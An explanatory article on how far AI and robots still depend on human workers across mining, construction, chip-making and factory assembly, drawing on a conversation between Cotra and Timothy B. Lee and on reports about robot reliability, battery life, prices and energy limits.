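People still do much of the work of keeping AI running. Cotra guesses that the world's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, but neither she nor Timothy B. Lee knows of a detailed count. In their conversation, they discuss how a study could produce one by going through the whole supply chain, from mines and power plants to chip factories, and recording which tasks machines can do without help.

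Mining is already partly automated. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of what robots could do in early 2026, reports that Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving trucks in remote mines. Hauling ore along a known route suits robots because errors of a few centimetres rarely matter. Lee is concerned about the remaining work, because a mine in Chile needs someone in the country to deal with whatever the machines can't.

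Construction is harder to automate because the site keeps changing. Robots can lay bricks, survey land or help with demolition, but each usually does only one job. Epoch AI did not test whether robots could repair industrial machinery, and the closest tasks it examined were connecting cables inside a computer and assembling furniture. No robot had attempted the complete cable task, and the best furniture robot placed planks while a person put in the screws.

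Chip-making depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories if all their workers disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on these tasks, and that a capable AI could learn much of the rest by trial and error. Lee isn't sure the incentive is that strong, since replacing the workers would save their salaries but might not make a factory run much faster.

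Robots are already doing some factory work. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese battery company CATL says its humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) reports that a Figure 02 robot spent 11 months loading parts at a BMW factory and helped build more than 30,000 cars. Samsung plans to automate its factories completely or almost completely by 2030. Most humanoid robots in factories are still being tested, though.

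Humanoid robots still have a long way to go in factory work. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that humanoids at a Chinese wheel-bearing factory take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker, and succeed more than 98% of the time. At 98%, a robot would fail about twice an hour, so someone would have to be nearby. In a year, about a dozen robots handled 60,000 parts in around 1,000 hours. Those hours seem to be the robots' combined total, because a single robot could handle that many parts in less than 700 hours. That would mean each robot worked for only about 80 hours.

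Battery life is another problem. Some multi-purpose robots run for only one or two hours on a charge, and the IEA estimates that batteries would have to store about twice as much energy per kilogram to last a full shift. At the current rate of improvement, that would take around ten years. Swapping batteries would help but add to the cost. Industrial humanoids cost at least $100,000, according to the IEA, although some manufacturers hope to lower that to between $20,000 and $30,000.

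Prices for simpler machines have fallen quickly. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to about $23,000. It adds that the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity, but that doing a task hundreds of times a day for years is much harder than doing it once. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics company Pantograph, expects a robot to be able to assemble copies of itself in less than two years. Someone would still need to supply the motors, chips and batteries for those copies.

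Binder argues that an AI able to do people's cognitive work could also do their physical work, because suitable machines are relatively easy to build. Epoch AI's findings partly support this. Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle is getting robots to handle new objects and places without extensive retraining, which is mostly a software problem. But better software would not fix a worn-out motor or a flat battery. Lee expects companies to keep pairing specialised machines with people who do the last few percent of the work.

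Energy could limit growth well before machines replaced the last worker. If robots did 99% of the work in every job, the same number of people could support 100 times as much output, provided they could all move to the remaining tasks. That is between six and seven doublings, probably more than the Earth could support. If robots did 95%, output could double a little over four times. The economy would still depend on people, but they would supply almost none of its energy, so its power sources would have to support nearly all of that growth.
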